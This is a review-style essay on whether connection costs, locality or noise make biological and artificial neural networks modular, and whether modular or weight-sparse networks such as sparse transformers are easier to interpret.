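The best-known evidence for changing goals comes from bacteria. In 2007 Merav Parter, Kashtan and Alon reported that bacterial metabolic networks, the chemical reactions that process nutrients, tend to be more modular in species whose environments change more often. The theory predicts this pattern, but it does not seem to be general. Espinosa-Soto notes that the metabolic networks of various flies and mammals do not follow it, and in 2013 Kazuhiro Takemoto questioned whether variable habitats promote modularity in metabolic networks at all. Tosh mentions that larger bacterial metabolic networks also tend to be more modular, which complicates the comparison. Even a secure correlation would not show whether the environments changed modularly, as the theory requires.

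*Evolution of Modularity* gives looser examples. Different bacteria need to approach or avoid different chemicals, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. The ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, has had nearly the same job throughout the history of life, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. These cases fit the theory, but Wentworth knew of no quantitative evidence that goals in nature vary in this way.

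### Are connection costs large enough?

When a reader raised the 2013 paper in the discussion of that post, Wentworth replied that connection costs were probably not the main cause of modularity across biology. Wentworth argued that if these costs were an important constraint, organisms should spend a large share of their resources on connections, which seemed plausible for the human brain but not for most organisms. Bacteria, for example, need few copies of each signalling molecule, so signalling uses little of their resources.

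This objection has some merit, but the share of resources is not quite the right measure. Natural selection can act on a small cost if other differences between organisms are even smaller, especially in very large populations such as bacterial ones. In the 2013 simulations, the cost mainly affected selection between networks that performed equally well, yet modules still evolved. Some of the costs that Clune and colleagues propose would also not appear in an energy budget, such as the delay that an extra step in a signalling pathway may add to an urgent response.

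However, a slight connection cost may matter less in organisms than in the simulations. On the retina task, a network can reach a perfect score, after which only the cost distinguishes it from other perfect networks. An organism may always be able to improve slightly, and an additional connection between modules may provide that improvement. A slight cost would then rarely decide which organism leaves more offspring.

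Wentworth also argued that the mechanism works only if the connection cost falls within a narrow range. If the cost is too low, it has no effect, and if it is too high, the network loses connections that it needs. Modules are found in nearly all known organisms and at many scales, which seems to require a cause that depends less on precise conditions.

The robustness checks in the 2013 paper partly address this, because the results did not depend on exactly how often connection cost counted in selection. The same was true with changing goals, where Clune and colleagues included cost in up to 95 per cent of comparisons.

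But these checks do not vary the weight of connection cost relative to performance, which is what Wentworth's objection concerns. The program compared the two measures separately, so it needed no rule for how many wrong answers a saved connection was worth. In nature, both affect the number of surviving offspring. Suppose a simulation subtracted a fixed penalty for each connection from the share of correct answers. One wrong answer in 256 lowers that share by about 0.4 percentage points. If the penalty were larger than that, a network would gain by dropping a connection even if it then got one more answer wrong. If the penalty were very small, chance could outweigh the saving. The range of penalties between these extremes that produces modules may be wide or narrow, and the 2013 checks do not show which.

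The AI Safety Camp team considered physical locality a more robust explanation for modularity than connection cost. Cells influence one another mainly through chemical and mechanical signals that act over short distances. This limits the size of any group of cells that must interact closely, so the body ends up with compact groups that do particular jobs. Locality acts as an extreme cost on length, because a connection is easy to make up to a certain distance and nearly impossible beyond it. The cost doesn't need to be finely balanced, since the limit holds however few resources the organism spends on signalling.

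Locality fits tissues and organs well, but it is less helpful for the genes and proteins inside a single bacterium, where most molecules can reach one another. Modules at that scale would require some other limit on connections, such as the space for regulatory proteins on the DNA, or a mechanism that works without one, such as specialisation or multiplicative mutation.

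## Whether trained neural networks become modular and interpretable

People on LessWrong, a web forum with a strong interest in AI safety, read the research on evolved modularity because modules might make AI models easier to understand. To train the neural network inside such a model, a program runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the strengths of its connections, called weights, to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the resulting computation, and it is usually hard to follow. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a network computes its outputs.

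The LessWrong argument has three premises: training favours modular networks, the modules match parts of the task, and people can understand those parts. If all three are true, someone could make sense of a trained network one module at a time. But some of the 2013 networks had clusters that matched nothing in the four-pixel problem, and a network might divide a task in ways people have no concepts for.

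### Two versions of the argument

In a later comment on the post about Alon's chapter, Wentworth argued that organisms, brains and machine-learning systems should all develop similar modules, because the modules reflect the relevant parts of the environment. On this view, trained networks should be interpretable, at least to people who know the environment the networks learned in. Wentworth added that the view still needed a more formal model to test, for example, whether different systems learn similar features.

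The AI Safety Camp team connected this to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that there are certain compact ways to summarise the world and that many kinds of learner, including people, will find the same ones. For example, temperature and terrain can change separately, and people also think about them separately. The team hoped that a model's goals might likewise occupy their own module, which people could inspect or protect from change during further training. The team described this idea as a story to motivate the research and highly doubted that it would work as a safety plan.

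Another LessWrong post argues that regularisation makes neural networks modular. Regularisation is a penalty that many training programs add to discourage large weights. An L1 penalty grows with the sum of the weights' sizes, and an L2 penalty with the sum of their squares. The post treats both penalties as connection costs because most of a network's adjustable numbers are weights. It also argues that modularity helps networks to generalise, meaning that they do well on examples they did not see in training.

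These posts misdescribe the 2013 paper in two ways. Clune and colleagues wrote that modularity probably has several causes, but the regularisation post rejects the view that connection costs cause all modularity in biological networks and attributes that view to them. The 2013 program favoured networks with lower connection costs but let them keep any connection that made them more accurate. The AI Safety Camp team mistakenly described this method as a limit on the total number of connections.

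### Weight penalties as connection costs

Whether a weight penalty works like a connection cost depends on its form. The table below compares four penalties on the two-input example from Kashtan and colleagues, in which the modular network has two connections of strength 1 and the non-modular network has four of strength 0.5.

| Penalty | Modular network | Tangled network | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
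| Sum of squared weights (L2) | 2 | 1 | Tangled |
| Sum of weight sizes (L1) | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Sum of log(1 + weight size) | 1.39 | 1.62 | Modular |
| Number of connections | 2 | 4 | Modular |

L2, a very common penalty, is the same squared cost that Kashtan and colleagues used, and it is lower for the tangled network. L1 is the same for one strong connection as for two weak ones with the same total strength. The example is tiny, and L1 does tend to remove connections in practice, but the example shows why the post cannot treat every weight penalty as the kind of cost that Clune and colleagues studied.

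None of these penalties depends on distance either. A commenter on the AI Safety Camp posts pointed out that distance limits connections in a body, but in a standard network layer every node can connect to every node in the next layer with no penalty for distance. The team replied that physical distance can't be the only cause of modules, because some designs that exist only on a computer are modular.

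The commenter also warned against confusing modularity with specialisation. Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond specifically to curves, which makes them specialised and fairly easy to interpret, but they need not belong to a cluster with few outside connections.

### Looking for modules in ordinary networks

The regularisation post's main evidence about trained networks came from clustering studies that Daniel Filan and colleagues published around 2020 and 2021. They measured modularity with the normalised cut. For each module, they divided the total weight of the connections leaving it by the total weight of the connections at its nodes, counting connections inside the module twice, and then added the results. A lower score means clearer modules. Two triangles joined by one connection score 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29, and two triangles joined by three connections score about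 0.67.

On this evidence, trained networks were more modular than networks with random starting weights. Weight penalties and pruning, which removes the least important connections, both increased modularity. But in 2022 the AI Safety Camp team relayed a later report from Filan that when the researchers repeated the experiments with a different measure, they found no more modularity than chance would produce. The claim that ordinary training produces modules therefore depended on the measure of modularity.

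A deeper objection to both Q and the normalised cut is that they are calculated from a network's weights, whereas understanding the network requires knowing which parts exchange information. Suppose two nodes in one module always have the same output, and both connect to a node in another module, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. Their signals cancel, so nothing passes between the modules, but Q still counts two connections between them because it uses only the sizes of the weights. Both scores also ignore nodes' thresholds, which can keep a node permanently inactive and so make its connections irrelevant.

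Measuring how closely the activity of two parts is related is not enough to tell whether they belong to the same module. The AI Safety Camp team gave the example of a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts will rise and fall together even if separate modules produce them. The team therefore proposed setting one node's activity artificially and measuring how another node responds. As of 2022, the team had tried this only in a simple thought experiment about coin tosses and had not settled which artificial values to use.

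One reader of the team's posts ran a similar small test of changing goals. Each network received two handwritten digits side by side and learned either to add them or to calculate weighted sums whose weights kept changing. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, since activity should change less in a network with a separate part for each digit. The change averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals. This suggests a modest effect, but there were only about four runs of each kind, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure.

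*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports the same difference between weights and computation in a vision transformer, a larger type of network that processes images. Pruning made the transformer's weights more modular but not its computation. A network whose weights score higher on modularity may therefore be no easier to understand.

### Adding a cost for distance

Researchers can also give artificial neurons positions and penalise long connections. In 2023 Liu and colleagues penalised weights in proportion to the length of the connection and let neurons swap places during training, which made structure visible in networks that learned mathematical formulas. In the same year Achterberg and colleagues gave the neurons of a network with loops fixed positions in a simulated space, and found that penalising length produced clusters.

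Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and controlled an agent in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In the other two, one two-dimensional and one three-dimensional, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The penalty on connections grew with the logarithm of each weight multiplied by the connection's length, so it favoured a few strong connections over many weak ones. The program also periodically moved neurons to shorten the wiring. After this training, the researchers removed very weak connections and trained the networks further without the penalty.

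The networks developed separate modules for movement along different axes. Networks trained without the distance weighting or without the neuron swaps were less modular. To check what the modules did, Soligo and colleagues set all the parameters in one module to −50, which effectively disabled it, and watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent in one network, and up and down moves by 95 per cent in another. This is stronger evidence of functional modularity than Q alone, because it shows how disabling a module changes the agent's behaviour.

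The penalty reduced the agents' average success by 11.4 per cent in the two-dimensional obstacle world and 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one, but only 0.8 per cent in the key world. Training took 17 per cent longer, but the final networks had roughly 89 to 97 per cent fewer parameters. In the 2013 simulations, by contrast, the connection cost had improved performance.

The researchers also trained a network to play the video game Pong. It became sparse but formed only one module. Sparse wiring made the network easier to interpret even without separate modules, because the researchers could see that it relied heavily on the opponent's position. This would be a weakness against an opponent with a different strategy.

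In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained networks in which signals took longer to travel between neurons that were further apart. The networks had a single recurrent hidden layer of 128 neurons, and training adjusted both the weights and the neurons' positions. If neurons can move freely and distance is only penalised, they should all drift together, which removes the pressure for local clusters. Here a long connection could be useful, because the task was to recognise spoken digits, where timing matters.

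Mészáros and colleagues compared an ordinary L1 penalty with one that also grew with distance, repeating each experiment with 20 random starts. As they strengthened the penalty, modularity kept rising with the distance-dependent version, but with ordinary L1 it rose at first and peaked before the strongest penalty. Ordinary L1 still produced more clustering, a measure of how often connected neurons form closed triangles. Stronger penalties also made the networks sparser and less accurate. The researchers measured modularity as Q without correcting for random networks, so part of its rise may come from sparsity. They could not say exactly what the groups of nearby neurons did, so the results are better evidence for modular wiring than for interpretable modules.

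### Noise as a cost on tangled wiring

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) reports the clearest test of ordinary weight penalties. The networks had four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 nodes. Each output was a different curved function of one input, so a perfectly modular solution would have four separate pathways. With no special pressure, training produced networks that mixed the inputs and then separated them again.

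Adding random noise that grew with each node's activity, as it does in real neurons, made the networks modular. An L2 penalty did not, and noise of a constant size also failed because on average it has the same effect as an L2 penalty. An L1 penalty made the networks very sparse but did not produce the four modules.

A network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and two outputs shows why the kind of noise matters. Each output should copy one input. In a modular version, each hidden node carries one input with a weight of 1. In a mixed version, each hidden node carries a blend of both inputs, with weights of about 0.71 or −0.71, and the unwanted parts cancel at the outputs. The squares of the outgoing weights sum to 2 in both networks, so L2 penalizes them equally. When only the first input is on, with a value of 1, the modular network has one active node with activity 1, and the mixed network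 has two with activity 0.71. If the noise variance is proportional to activity, the expected squared error is about 1.41 times as large in the mixed network.

Qian and colleagues turned this effect into a penalty that needs no actual noise:

penalty = Σ w² × h²

Here h is the activity of a node, w is the weight of a connection leaving it, and the sum covers every connection. The penalty produced modules in deep networks, provided the nodes did not level off at high activity. It worked poorly with the tanh function used in the 2013 networks.

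Dropout, a common training method that switches off nodes at random, also produced modules. The probability of switching off a node was 5 per cent in these experiments. The regularisation post had predicted this result on the grounds that dropout rewards backup modules. Qian and colleagues instead explain it by treating dropout as another form of noise that grows with activity, because switching off a node that sends a strong signal causes a larger error.

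The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network needs examples in which that input differs but the other inputs are similar, and such examples become rarer as inputs are added. Activity-based penalties may therefore be less effective on tasks with many parts, unless something else guides the network towards dividing the task correctly.

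The same study supports part of the claim that modularity improves generalisation. The researchers built networks with two separate input pathways and trained them on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only the half of the input range where both inputs had the same sign. Most of these networks also gave good answers in the other half, while fully connected networks did much worse. About two or three in 20 of the modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training examples but failed elsewhere. Because the researchers chose the modules to match the task, the experiment shows the value of having the right modules but doesn't show that training will find them.

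### Weight-sparse transformers

Most of these networks were tiny. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested sparsity in transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. They trained the models at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This method caps the number of connections, whereas the 2013 experiments imposed a cost on them.

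The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of nodes and connections that could do the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activity. Among models with similar overall prediction error, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, which have no such limit on their weights.

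The quotation-mark circuit needed only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double, and a later part of the model copies this information to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues also traced how a model tracks nested lists. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. Successful predictions like this are better evidence that researchers understand a model than the small size of a circuit is.

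However, a small circuit is not necessarily a module. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The main components of the list circuit have 283 such connections. These numerous outside connections are evidence against calling either set of components a module. The study therefore supports a link between sparsity and interpretability but does not show that modularity explains it.

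A circuit can also be easy to understand and still misrepresent how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues had shown that deleting a circuit severely harms performance on its task, but acknowledged that holding the nodes outside it at their average activity is an imperfect test.

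Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights instead of choosing circuits. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for when that weight mattered. A good rule had to account for at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text. They then tested the best rule on ten new samples.

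| Model | Type | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Python model from Gao and colleagues | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Story model from Drori | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model from Drori | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small language model | Dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training made a large difference, but most of the remaining weights still had no reliable rule. The rules covered only short patterns of text, so the method may have missed weights with more abstract roles. It also identifies when a weight matters but not what it computes. In one neuron that responds to numbers, for example, different incoming weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test whether such weights belong to modules.

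The main obstacle to wider use is computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser without changing its size also makes its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights can improve both prediction and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a special model a downside, but accepts it because it makes the circuits very clean.

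Sparse models may be more useful for studying dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with a translation between their internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also presents a sparse model as a controlled testbed for interpretability research.

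Special training may not always be necessary to find sparse circuits. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a small number of active features, because they expect individual neurons to be too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in language models' standard processing layers give an equally sparse description, and used them to trace circuits. Here, sparsity means that a computation uses relatively few neurons, which can happen even in a densely connected network without modules.
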